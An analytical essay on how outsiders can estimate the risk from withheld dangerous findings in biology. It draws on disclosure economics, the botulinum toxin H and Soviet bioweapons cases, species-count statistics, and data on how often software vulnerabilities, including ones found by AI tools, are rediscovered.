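Economists have studied silence mainly among people with something to sell, and under some conditions they reach a much harsher conclusion. In Milgrom's model, a salesman can conceal facts about a product but cannot lie about them, perhaps because the law forbids it or because the buyer can test the product. The buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, and responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever is withheld is as bad as it could be. The salesman therefore does best to reveal everything that matters to the buyer's decision.

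*Silence is Safest* (2018), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, explains the reasoning step by step, which economists call *unravelling*. If five firms are worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, and investors know these values but not which firm is which, they will value each firm at the average, 60, when all five stay silent. The firms worth 80 and 100 therefore gain by proving what they are worth. Once they do, the average of the silent firms drops to 40, so the firm worth 60 speaks too. The average then drops to 30, and the firm worth 40 speaks. Only one firm is still silent, and investors can infer that it is worth 20.

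Milgrom's proof is more general. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product. The buyer's opinion is therefore never lower than the full facts would justify. But a rational buyer must be right on average, which would be impossible if his opinion were sometimes too high and never too low. So he ends up with the same opinion as if the salesman had hidden nothing. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to a 1980 working paper by Sanford Grossman.

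This reasoning doesn't apply to dangerous research, because it requires the buyer to be able to verify that the seller has reported everything he knows, and outsiders can't verify that about a laboratory. If it did apply, they would have to assume the worst about every laboratory that declined to talk. Milgrom suggested studying a salesman when the buyer doesn't know how much he knows, but did not pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers keep quiet about information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news.

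An example shows how this stops the unravelling. Suppose a firm may be worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a quarter of managers don't know their firm's value. Managers who know their firm is worth more than 33 will prove it, and those who know it is worth less will stay silent. Half of the silent managers are then ignorant, with firms worth 50 on average, and half are informed, with firms worth about 17 on average. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they will pay the average, about 33. A manager whose firm is worth 20 therefore gains by staying silent, and investors can't force that manager to reveal the value.

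Most outsiders are in the investors' position when they look at a biology laboratory that has published nothing alarming. The laboratory may be withholding a dangerous result, but it is far more likely that it never found one.

### Silence that protects other people

The managers and salesmen in these models stay silent for their own benefit. A biologist who withholds a dangerous method is trying to protect other people, so she is under less pressure to speak. A firm loses money when investors grow suspicious, but the biologist loses little when strangers suspect that her field contains some unnamed danger, and publishing the method would still help an attacker just as much. Giving up credit for the discovery puts some pressure on her to publish, but that pressure doesn't grow as her audience becomes more suspicious.

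The biologist also can't choose who reads what she publishes. *Silence is Safest* deals with firms that don't know what their audience wants to hear, and for which saying nothing may be safest. The biologist knows that some readers would use her result to develop a vaccine and that a few might use it to make a weapon. She may be willing to tell the vaccine developers everything privately. Whether or not she does, her result won't appear in the public literature, so an outsider can't infer from its absence that defenders are uninformed.

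Suspicion matters to the biologist only because news that she has found something would be an attention hazard. She therefore wants to be indistinguishable from colleagues who have found nothing. This confusion is part of the protection, though it hurts the investors in Dye's model. The drawback is that vaccine developers don't know to ask her.

If only laboratories with dangerous results refuse to answer questions, a refusal reveals the danger, so laboratories with harmless results have to refuse sometimes too. A laboratory can avoid revealing a dangerous result by deciding before an experiment not to discuss the outcome, whatever it is, but then it can't reassure anyone when the outcome is harmless. Another way is to keep publishing the harmless parts of a subject. If Western physicists had continued to publish a few dull papers on fission, Flyorov would have had less to notice, though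 each paper might have given away a useful fact.

### Reassuring findings

A laboratory that tests a feared possibility can usually report that it doesn't work without helping an attacker, but may hesitate to report that it does. So when outsiders know that a test took place, a missing result is worrying. Suppose that 20% of tests give alarming results, and that researchers publish 30% of those and 80% of the reassuring ones. Out of 1,000 tests, 140 alarming results and 160 reassuring ones stay unpublished. So if a known test has produced no paper, the chance that its result was alarming is 140 ÷ 300, or about 47%.

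This is consistent with the rule about ordinary silence, because the reader is now missing a reassuring report as well as an alarming one. The calculation also depends on knowing that somebody ran the test. If researchers have tested only one suspicion in ten, and outsiders can't tell which, hearing nothing about a particular suspicion raises its probability only from 20% to 21%. A public list of funded projects could turn the weak signal into the strong one by showing which experiments should have produced a paper. The list would help people estimate the hidden dangers, but it would also be an attention hazard.

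Reassurance about some subjects can also reveal something about others. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the rest is no better than the least favourable one he has heard. Similarly, if a health agency has studied ten possible threats and announces that three are nothing to worry about, a reader might wonder whether the other seven are more worrying. The inference is weaker than in the sales model, since the agency may not have finished its work on those seven.

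The rule that reassuring findings are easier to publish has several exceptions. An explanation of why a method fails can save an attacker from wasting time on it, or show what would need to change for it to work. A government with a good way of detecting an attack may keep it secret so that nobody tries to get around it. Harmless results can also be dull, and a scientist may never write them up. Goldberg's friend was wrong about a piece of very good news that few outlets had covered. Alarming results can make a scientist's career. The mousepox and H5N1 papers were both published and became famous, although nobody can compare them with results that never came out.

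These exceptions can cancel the effect or reverse it. If researchers publish only 30% of reassuring results, the same share as alarming ones, a missing paper from a known test leaves the probability at 20%. If they publish only 10% of reassuring results, because the rest seem too dull to write up, a missing paper lowers the probability to about 16%.

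## Is the hidden part worse than the visible part?

Researchers can publish most of the dangers they find and still hide most of the potential harm, if the few they withhold are the worst. Someone who learns that biologists withhold findings may therefore conclude that the situation is worse than it looks. That conclusion treats three separate claims as one: that there are more dangers than one knows about, that the unknown dangers are more severe than the known ones, and that the total risk is higher than one's estimate.

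### An estimate can include dangers nobody has named

There are almost certainly more dangers in biology than any one person knows about, but this doesn't show that anyone's estimate of the total is too low. A motor insurer can't name the accidents its customers will have next year, but its forecast can still be right because it uses accident rates, which include accidents nobody can foresee individually.

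Suppose two readers can name the same dangers, which account for 200 units of expected harm (the damage a danger would do multiplied by its probability) out of a true total of 700. One assumes that the literature is complete and estimates 200. The other guesses that it covers only a quarter of the harm and estimates 800, which is much closer. If the second reader then hears that a laboratory has found something terrible and won't describe it, she has no reason to raise her estimate, because she had already assumed that such findings existed. She should raise it only if she learns that they are more common or more severe than she thought.

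Readers can seldom tell how much a published estimate allows for hidden dangers. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an engineered pandemic will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects, at 1 in 30. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, reviews Ord's arguments and finds mostly familiar facts that sceptics also accept, which he thinks fall well short of supporting the number. He also complains that effective altruists, many of whom give similarly high estimates, have been reluctant to tell him directly what the threat is supposed to be. An outsider can't tell whether these estimates are too high or reflect dangers that the estimators know or suspect but won't describe. Anyone who raises Ord's 1 in 30 because biologists withhold findings may therefore be counting the same dangers twice.

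### If the worst findings are published least

The case for pessimism is that people withhold findings because they are dangerous, so the most dangerous ones are the least likely to be published. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| | Mild | Moderate | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of dangers | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 |
| Expected harm from each | 1 | 10 | 100 | |
| Share published | 90% | 50% | 10% | |
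| Harm from published dangers | 72 | 75 | 50 | 197 |
| Harm from unpublished dangers | 8 | 75 | 450 | 533 |

The *visible share* is the fraction of a field's total expected harm that comes from dangers a given person knows about. For someone who has read the whole literature and heard nothing in private, it is 197 ÷ 730, or 27%. The share is this low even though that reader knows 80 of the 100 dangers, because the average unpublished danger is about eleven times as harmful as the average published one.

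The gap exists entirely because researchers are more likely to withhold severe dangers. If they published 80% of dangers at every level of severity, the reader would know about the same number of dangers and the visible share would be 80%. If they published half of the severe ones rather than a tenth, the visible share would be 54%. Nobody can check which rate is realistic, because there is no count of the severe findings that stayed private.

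The argument also applies only to dangers that somebody has found and kept private. Nobody chose to hide the undiscovered ones, so secrecy gives no reason to think they are worse than average.

### Findings that nobody else has checked

The main reply is that private findings are less reliable, because they may have been checked only by their discoverer and a few trusted colleagues, while any scientist can test a published result and some will be eager to prove it wrong. If half the unpublished severe findings in the example are mistaken, their harm falls from 450 to 225, the total falls to 505, and the visible share rises to 39%, so most of the harm is still hidden. About three-quarters of those findings would have to be mistaken for the visible share to reach half.

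When severe dangers are rare, even careful researchers could easily be wrong in half the cases where they withhold a finding. Suppose that 5 findings in 100 are severe, and that researchers recognise all of them but also misjudge 5% of the other 95 as severe. If they withhold everything that looks severe, they will withhold 5 findings correctly and about 5 by mistake.

Researchers can also underestimate a danger. One expert interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that secrecy leads people both to underestimate and to overestimate risks. Another suspected severe mistakes in colleagues' threat models but had too little information to identify them. Overestimates are less likely to be corrected, because a scientist who wrongly thinks a result catastrophic may not show it to anyone who could find the mistake. If the scientist wrongly thinks it harmless, they will probably publish it, and a reader may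 then notice the danger.

### Botulinum toxin H

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, paralyses its victims and is the most poisonous substance known. The US government stockpiles an antitoxin containing antibodies against the seven long-established types, A to G. Stephen Arnon's group at the California Department of Public Health found that bacteria from a sick baby made type B and a second toxin. None of the antitoxins the group tried neutralised the second toxin, so the group announced it as type H, the first new type in more than 40 years.

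The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the toxin in October 2013 and let Arnon leave out the genetic sequence, which the journal normally requires authors to make public. The plan was to withhold it until someone had developed a countermeasure. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reported that one of the journal's reviewers had objected that the main paper would be of little value to medicine or biodefence without the sequence, and had suggested waiting a year or two to publish everything. CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin* described how six biosecurity experts nevertheless praised the journal's "prudence and responsibility". Harvard's Belfer Center stated as fact that the toxin had no antidote, though hardly anyone outside Arnon's group had been able to test the claim.

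The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, first asked for the bacterial strain in 2011 and did not receive it until January 2014. In May 2012, officials from the CDC, the National Institutes of Health, the Defense Department and the FBI met Arnon and asked for it again so that they could test existing treatments. Four months later, one of the officials wrote to Arnon that he would "simply declare defeat" if the talks remained unproductive.

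Andreas Rummel, who studies the toxin in Hannover, told NPR that when he asked Arnon for the sequence, Arnon advised him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Rummel suspected that type H was a hybrid of known types. He said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories around the world diagnose patients poisoned by it. The journal's editors had expected Arnon to share his strain and data with reputable scientists, but they had no arrangement to ensure he did.

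The secrecy reflected the discoverer's own judgement of the danger, which federal scientists had been unable to assess. Readers had some reason to think the government had confirmed the danger, because a commentary in the journal said that a government committee had reviewed and approved the papers' submission. Korch (2014), in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, replied on behalf of the US health department that officials had never seen the manuscripts, had no authority to approve them and had not recommended withholding the sequence. The California department also admitted it had wrongly told reporters that federal agencies were behind the decision.

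Once the CDC had the strain, its scientists and a team at the University of Wisconsin found that type A antitoxin neutralised the new toxin in mice and in cultured nerve cells. The toxin was a hybrid, as Rummel had suspected. Robert Tauxe of the CDC, quoted in Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014), compared it to the scissors on a Swiss Army knife. The scissors, which do the damage, resemble those of type F, while the handle, which the immune system recognises, closely resembles that of type A. Susan Maslanka, who led the new study, told CIDRAP that the California group might have used an older and weaker antitoxin, though she called this a guess.

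The correction was slightly too reassuring. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019), in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060 Is Immunologically Equivalent to BoNT/HA*, report that neutralising the new toxin takes about 500 times as much of the stockpiled antitoxin as neutralising ordinary type A, so one vial might not be enough for some patients. Arnon and another of the discoverers co-wrote the paper and had a reputation to defend, but a review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, also finds existing antitoxins between 20 and more than 500 times less effective against the new toxin, depending on the product. The original claim that no antitoxin worked was wrong, but the discoverers had found a real weakness in the existing antitoxins.

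This case supports the view that scientists should discount untested alarms, although a single case can't show by how much. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution about information can make a risk harder to assess. The mistake was discovered only because Arnon had published something. If he had kept the whole discovery private, Rummel would not have known to ask for the sequence, and anyone Arnon had told might still believe that the toxin was untreatable.

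### A real weapons programme and an imaginary one

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-known case of a hidden danger that was larger than outsiders realised. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, a few months after its leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's written testimony to the US Congress (2014), describes 40 to 50 research and production sites. Several plants were ready to start production if war with the United States seemed likely, and together they could have made thousands of tons of biological agents within a year. A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* reports that *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, puts the workforce at 65,000.

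*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that outsiders learned the full scale of the Soviet bioweapons programme only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Zilinskas explains that their testimony covered only the nominally civilian part. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part, which the open literature did not describe. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to foreign inspectors.

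The Soviet programme was large but not necessarily effective. By 1990 its stockpiles still held only strains without genetic modification, and its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States beyond Alaska. Leitenberg found no evidence for the intercontinental missile warheads that others had reported. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert who thought the Soviet scientists never produced anything that would have changed the outcome of a war or even a battle. But the expert was judging mainly from the civilian side of the programme, so this assessment is too reassuring if the military side achieved more.

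Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. The American government renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped. The FBI and the US Army encouraged this belief by passing false reports of a secret programme through a double agent. The National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the deception ended by the middle of that year.

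Soviet intelligence never worked out where in the United States the supposed programme could be, but the field was so secretive that this was only weak evidence against the programme's existence. The Federation of American Scientists' article says the false reports may have strengthened the Soviet belief in a US programme, and that this belief spurred the Soviet programme. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the reports did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. So it is unclear how much harm the deception did, but the programme that Soviet officials feared did not exist.

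Secrecy therefore led outsiders to underestimate one programme and Soviet officials to imagine another. Two cases can't show which mistake is more common, and a longer list would be biased because it would leave out programmes that are still secret.

### Practical know-how

A finding is harmful only if someone can use it. Lewis and colleagues list money, time, equipment and *tacit knowledge* among the things that limit misuse. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and that a written description doesn't fully convey. One of the experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours said that virologists need decades of training to work with a particular family of viruses. This expert thought that a weapon people imagine someone building in a garage in two months would take two years, cost a great deal and probably get its maker caught. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with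 advanced skills in chemistry and biology and killed people with nerve agents, but its attempt to make an anthrax weapon failed.

These obstacles reduce the total risk. Whether they also reduce the hidden share depends on which dangers they affect. If a lack of know-how cut the harm from every danger in the earlier example to a tenth, the total would fall from 730 to 73 and the visible share would stay at 27%. If it did so only for the severe dangers, perhaps because they require the most skill, the total would fall to 280 and the visible share would rise to 54%. Subtracting these obstacles from an estimate that already allows for them would count them twice.

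Tacit knowledge gives much less protection against a state. Leitenberg reports that after 1945 the Soviet programme benefited from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the American wartime programme. The Soviet Union had trained staff and laboratories, so its scientists could use what they read. Know-how also doesn't always stay in the laboratory where people learned it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the hardest part of a dangerous project may be the skill to perform a technique, so an innocent-looking advance that makes the technique easier could help an attacker more than an alarming experimental result.

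### Defences that are also secret

Governments and laboratories may keep remedies secret as well as dangers. Someone who hears about the danger but not the remedy will overestimate the risk. In the earlier example, if secret defences prevented 60% of the harm from the unpublished severe dangers, that harm would fall from 450 to 180 and the visible share would rise to 43%.

Toxin H is a small real example. On 11 December 2014, scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the genetic sequence that Arnon had withheld. According to CIDRAP, there was apparently no published report at the time that existing antitoxins worked. Someone who read only the journals could have thought that a federal agency had just released the sequence of an untreatable poison. The FDA scientists knew the toxin was treatable because they were aware of the CDC's early results. Tauxe explained those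 results in a news story a week later, and the full study followed in June 2015.

Some defences are easier to hide than others. A government might keep a method of detecting an attack secret for years, but doctors can't use an antitoxin they have never heard of. A secret defence may also protect only the country that has it, and it can't discourage an attacker who doesn't know it exists.

Governments can also hide weaknesses in well-known defences. The official who wrote to Arnon in 2012 was worried that the country might be vulnerable to a poison it had thought it could treat. If the government had confirmed this, it would have had good reason to keep quiet until it had a better antitoxin, and outsiders would have gone on trusting the stockpile. So an outsider who lowers a risk estimate to allow for secret remedies should also consider raising it to allow for secret gaps.

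## Can the size of the hidden part be estimated?

The visible share in the earlier example was based on invented numbers, because nobody can count the findings other people withhold. Ecologists have a similar problem with beetles in a forest. They never see every species, but they can estimate how many they have missed from how often they find the same ones. The more often their traps catch species already on the list, the closer the list probably is to complete. The same method can work for dangers, with research teams in place of traps, but only if the teams search and report in the right way.

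### Two lists and their overlap

The simplest method is *capture-recapture*. A biologist catches 20 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later she catches 15 fish and finds marks on 5 of them, or one third. Presumably one third of all the fish in the lake are marked too, and since she marked 20, the lake holds about 60.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that two teams independently search the same field for dangers. Team A finds 20, team B finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. Team A found a third of B's dangers. If A was equally likely to find any danger, it found about a third of all of them:

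total = (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ finds in common = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60

Together the teams know 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 dangers, so about 30 are still hidden from both. They have to compare their lists to count the overlap, though cryptography can let them do so without revealing the lists to each other.

A small overlap gives a rough estimate. If there are 60 dangers, the overlap will usually vary by chance between 3 and 7, and the formula then gives estimates from 100 for an overlap of 3 to 43 for an overlap of 7.

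### Counting the rare reports

Sometimes there are no separate lists, only a pile of reports in which some dangers come up repeatedly. Alan Turing and his colleague Jack Good developed a method for this situation, now called *Good-Turing* estimation, while breaking German codes in the Second World War. Suppose 10 of 50 reports each describe a danger that no other report mentions. If someone had read all but one of the reports, the remaining one would describe a danger new to them in 10 of the 50 possible cases. The next report therefore has about a 10 ÷ 50 = 20% chance of describing a new danger.

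This estimate applies to the next report and doesn't determine how many hidden dangers there are. Two hidden dangers that each account for 10% of reports would give the same 20% as 200 that each account for 0.1%.

The statistician Anne Chao found a way to put a minimum on the number. Suppose a danger turns up λ times on average in a pile of this size, and that reports arrive independently. The chances that it turns up zero times, once and twice are then e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ ÷ 2. Adding each of these over all the dangers gives the expected number that nobody reports (f0), that one report mentions (f1) and that two reports mention (f2). A standard result in algebra, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, says that f1² can't exceed 2 × f0 × f2. Rearranging gives *Chao's lower bound*:

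f0 ≥ f1² ÷ (2 × f2)

If the pile of 50 reports contains 10 dangers reported once, 5 reported twice and 8 reported more often, its readers know of 23. At least 10² ÷ (2 × 5) = 10 more are probably hidden, for a total of at least 33. The estimate of hidden dangers is exactly 10 if every danger is equally easy to find, and higher if some are harder to find than others.

### Which way the estimates err

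The table shows how far capture-recapture can go wrong. All the numbers are invented.

| Problem | True total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both teams search only the half of the field that holds 60 of the dangers | 120 | 60 |
| Each team finds 80% of 20 easy dangers and 5% of 80 hard ones | 100 | 31 |
| Neither team will list the 15 worst dangers | 60 | 45 |
| The teams divide up the field, so only 2 finds match instead of 5 | 60 | 150 |
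| Team B leaves out 4 of the 5 dangers that A has already published | 60 | 220 |
| A fifth of each team's finds are mistaken, and no mistakes match | 38 | 60 |

The first three problems make the estimate too low, and they are likely to occur together. Scientists with similar training look in similar places, find the easy dangers first, and roughly agree on which findings are too dangerous to list. In the second row, each team finds 20 dangers, and 13 of them are the same. The teams would reasonably conclude that they had nearly finished, when they had missed three-quarters of the dangers.

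Withholding distorts the estimate when it depends on what the danger is or on who else has reported it, but not when it is random. If team A left out half its list at random, it would report 10 dangers, about 2.5 of them would match B's, and the estimate would still be 10 × 15 ÷ 2.5 = 60.

The Good-Turing method still works when some dangers are easier to find than others, because it estimates only the chance that the next report from the same kind of search will describe a new danger. Its estimate is too low for someone who plans to search elsewhere. Chao's bound also remains a valid minimum when some dangers are hard to find, but it may be far below the true number. Neither method can account for dangers that people never report. If researchers write freely about familiar dangers and withhold new ones, few dangers will be reported only once, and both estimates will fall towards zero even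 while people are making new discoveries.

Scientific journals create the opposite problem. They reward whoever is first, so a second team that finds the same danger may never publish it. If each of 50 papers describes a different danger, Good-Turing gives a 100% chance that the next will be new, and Chao's formula divides by zero. The methods need records of repeat discoveries, so a count of published papers on dangerous biology would be nearly useless for this purpose.

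### Secret software flaws before AI

Software companies keep such records. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet publicly fixed. Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret so they can break into computers. This secrecy is harder to justify if criminals are likely to find the same flaws. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often this happens, but their figures are out of date because AI tools have since changed how people search for flaws.

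For the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained data on 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) that a private group had built between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 0.87% of the flaws in the group's stockpile over 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the whole 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before someone else disclosed its flaw.

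The yearly rate and the average lifetime don't fit together well. The model behind the 6.9-year average assumes a constant risk of discovery. Under that assumption, the average implies that outsiders find about 13% of flaws each year, more than twice the headline rate. The two figures probably differ because the calculations included different flaws. The average lifetime is based on only 127 exploits and leaves out those whose fate was uncertain and those that stopped working when programmers rewrote the code.

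In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to the software's developers. Of 2,679 records, almost all for serious flaws, 340 (12.7%) had a duplicate. The rate was 21.9% for the Android phone system, 14% for the Firefox browser, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, though the OpenSSL figure rests on two duplicates. An earlier version, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), had put the rate at 15% to 20% within a year. The researchers lowered it after checking Chrome's records by hand and finding that some duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting twice.

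Even the corrected rate could be too low or too high. It could be too low because the study could count a second discovery only if someone reported it before the developers released a fix, which may take as little as a week. Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two groups found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL credited only one of them in its records. The rate could also be too high, since people who hunt for flaws look where others are succeeding, so some of the duplicates were not independent.

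The two teams disagreed about how often others find a secret flaw. Herr and colleagues did not believe that the rate could stay below 1% for 90 days, because their own rate reached 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android in about that time. They accepted that RAND was asking a different question. RAND compared one private stockpile with what became public, whereas Herr and colleagues compared reports from any two people. Jason Healey of Columbia University told The Intercept (2017) that RAND's comparison missed the overlap between secret stockpiles, which critics of stockpiling fear most. If two governments held the same flaw and neither disclosed it, RAND would have counted no match.

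The estimated size of the hidden part depends heavily on the match rate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that public researchers disclose 100 flaws in a year and that these include 5.76% of a private stockpile. If the stockpile is typical of all such flaws, the researchers have found 5.76% of the total, so the total is about 1,700. With a match rate of 12.7%, it would be about 800.

But the stockpile may not be typical. Ablon and Bogart suggest that low overlap could mean flaws are either plentiful or very hard to find. They also think private groups may look for different flaws than public researchers do and use different techniques, which would make the estimate of 1,700 too high.

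There is also some evidence that the worst flaws are harder to find. Bugcrowd, which connects firms with people who look for flaws, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two levels of severity. These are one company's internal figures. If the pattern holds elsewhere, an estimate that treats all flaws alike will be too low for the severe ones.

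### What AI found in 2026

In 2026, AI tools searched old code far more thoroughly than people had, which gave a rough test of how much earlier searches had missed. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, examines more than 300,000 public records of software flaws. The number of flaws disclosed more than doubled in 2026, and a growing share were severe. Reports of severe flaws that had survived for at least a decade in widely used code became several times more common.

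The old flaws are the best evidence of a large hidden stock. A rise in the total could come partly from mistakes in new code, but a flaw that had survived for ten years was already there when RAND's data ended in 2016. Experts and automated tools had been examining some of this code the whole time. An outsider who inferred from the lack of reports that the code was nearly clean would have been wrong.

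Nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. Lbath and colleagues cite one earlier study that found no clear sign of flaws running out in mature software, and another that found a falling discovery rate in the OpenBSD operating system after years of inspection. But a falling rate may mean only that the easy flaws have been found. Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, cites the argument that testing soon brings diminishing returns in large systems because it removes the most obvious flaws first.

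Overlap between reports has risen as well. Willy Tarreau, who helps maintain the Linux operating system, wrote in *Significant raise of reports* (2026) that reports to its security list had risen from two or three a week to five to ten a day. Most were correct, and every day two people reported the same flaw, which he said had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

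With so many duplicates, the capture-recapture formula would suggest that few flaws remain. But Torvalds blamed the duplicates on people using the same tools, which is the first problem in the table, so the estimate would be too low. A few months earlier, it might have been too high. LWN reports that early in the year the maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, was complaining that AI-generated reports were wrong. Two months later he was spending hours a day on "really good" ones. Wrong reports seldom match each other, so a large number of them would inflate the estimate.

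Researchers can check these errors directly when they know the true total. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) gave ten inexpensive AI models the source files containing 95 real flaws and let each model search four times. The best model found 65 flaws and the worst found 38. When the models also had a short summary of the code, all ten found the same 21 flaws and all ten missed the same 11.

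If the flaws had all been equally easy to find and the models had searched independently, the chance of all ten missing a given flaw would have been about 1 in 3,000. Across 95 flaws, that gives an expected 0.03 flaws missed by every model, but the true number was 11. Someone who saw only the ten lists and made those assumptions would have concluded that the 84 flaws found were the only ones. Of the 11 that every model missed, 9 were in programs written in C, the language of much basic infrastructure. Every model found 21 of the flaws, and 18 of those were in two languages used mainly for websites.

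The real gap is probably larger. Simecek and colleagues work for AISLE, a company whose AI system had found all 95 flaws, so the test includes only flaws that such a system can find. They also told the models which files to search.

Different tools don't always find the same flaws. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. Given the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. This casts some doubt on Torvalds's claim, quoted by Tom's Hardware, that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". Six flaws are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that whoever has the best tool may know of flaws that others can't yet find.

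None of these rates applies to biology. Software developers receive reports in one place, can usually test whether a flaw is real, and can record when two people find the same one. Biologists have no central place to report dangers, and testing a suspected danger may mean creating it. But the estimates err in the same directions in both fields, because those directions depend on how people search and report. For example, two groups of biologists who trained together and read the same papers are likely to underestimate what they have both missed.

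### Asking people for a number

When there are no lists to compare, the remaining option is to ask experts how large the total risk is. A forecaster can account for dangers she knows about privately, or only suspects, without describing them. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting world events) answered such questions and were encouraged to change each other's minds.

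A commenter on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the superforecasters thought engineered pathogens were 13.5% as likely as nuclear war to cause human extinction by 2100, while the experts thought they were 1.8 times as likely. These ratios differ by a factor of about 13, although part of the difference may come from the two groups' views of nuclear war.

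The experts may have known about dangers that the superforecasters had not heard of. They may also have overestimated the risk, since people who think a danger is serious are more likely to make a career of studying it. A second commenter, who organises a local group, says that biologists and engineers in the group who might have suited biosecurity dismissed it because they could not see the threat models that worry people in the field. If many sceptics stay out of the field for this reason, a panel of experts will give higher estimates even if none of them knows a secret.

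Forecasting tournaments normally deal with disagreements by having people explain their reasons, but a forecaster can't explain a withheld finding. Suppose 18 of 20 forecasters put a risk at 1%, and the other two, who know of a withheld finding, put the risk at 10%. The median is 1% and the average is 1.9%. Both figures are far too low if the two are right, but the median is the better guide if the finding is mistaken, as was the claim that botulinum toxin H was untreatable. The organisers can't tell from the forecasts which is the case.

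Agreement among forecasters can also mislead. One complaint in the post is that junior people in the field defer to senior ones without fully understanding their reasons. If ten forecasters have adopted one senior colleague's view, their ten answers contain little more information than one, just as ten people searching the Linux code with the same tool don't make ten independent searches.

Organisers could learn more by asking each forecaster for separate estimates of the risk from published dangers and the risk from everything else. If the experts and superforecasters agreed on the first estimate but differed on the second, the hidden dangers would be the source of their disagreement. This would still not show whether the experts based their second estimate on findings they had seen, rumours about other people's findings, or a general sense that the field is dangerous.

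## How far should one trust people who say they have seen worse?

Someone who works in biosecurity may tell a funder or an official that the danger is much worse than the public evidence suggests, decline to give details because they are hazardous, and still ask for money or new rules. The listener can't examine the evidence, so the decision depends on how far to trust the speaker. The listener could leave a real danger unaddressed by trusting too little, or let a mistaken person direct a whole field by trusting too much.

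### A philosopher who asked for the details

In July 2023, David Thorstad, the philosopher who disputes Toby Ord's estimate of the risk, wrote on his blog, Reflective Altruism, that he had asked high-ranking members of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, for the reasons for their claims. Some of them worked in biosecurity. They told him that the details were an information hazard. He proposed that they let outside officials at a major health agency or the CIA judge the matter, and they refused. One of them understood why he could not believe claims that nobody would defend in detail, and accepted his disbelief.

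Thorstad could not assess the withheld evidence, so he assessed the published arguments. He collected a dozen reasons for doubting that biological catastrophe is likely to end humanity's prospects this century, and judged the arguments, including Ord's, too weak to overcome them. His objection has force even if the insiders are honest, because outsiders who accept claims they cannot test would believe a mistaken group as readily as a correct one.

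His account gives only one side of these conversations, and he also appeals to authority. He wrote that most experts are deeply sceptical of Ord's estimate. A commenter checked his support for this claim and found two papers with seven authors in total, plus a panel of four experts that one of those authors had convened.

### Advice that doesn't need the secret

Gregory Lewis gave the best answer to this objection in his comments on the post by Crawford and colleagues, though he was not writing about Thorstad. He argued that information that is less hazardous is enough for most decisions. Someone choosing a career or making a small donation needs to know that biological catastrophes are a serious possibility, and published facts can show that. A few people, such as someone dividing a large budget between causes, may need to know more, and insiders can tell them privately. Lewis thought that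 telling everyone else would add little benefit and much more danger. Nobody can take back a disclosure, so he would at least try sharing the information privately first.

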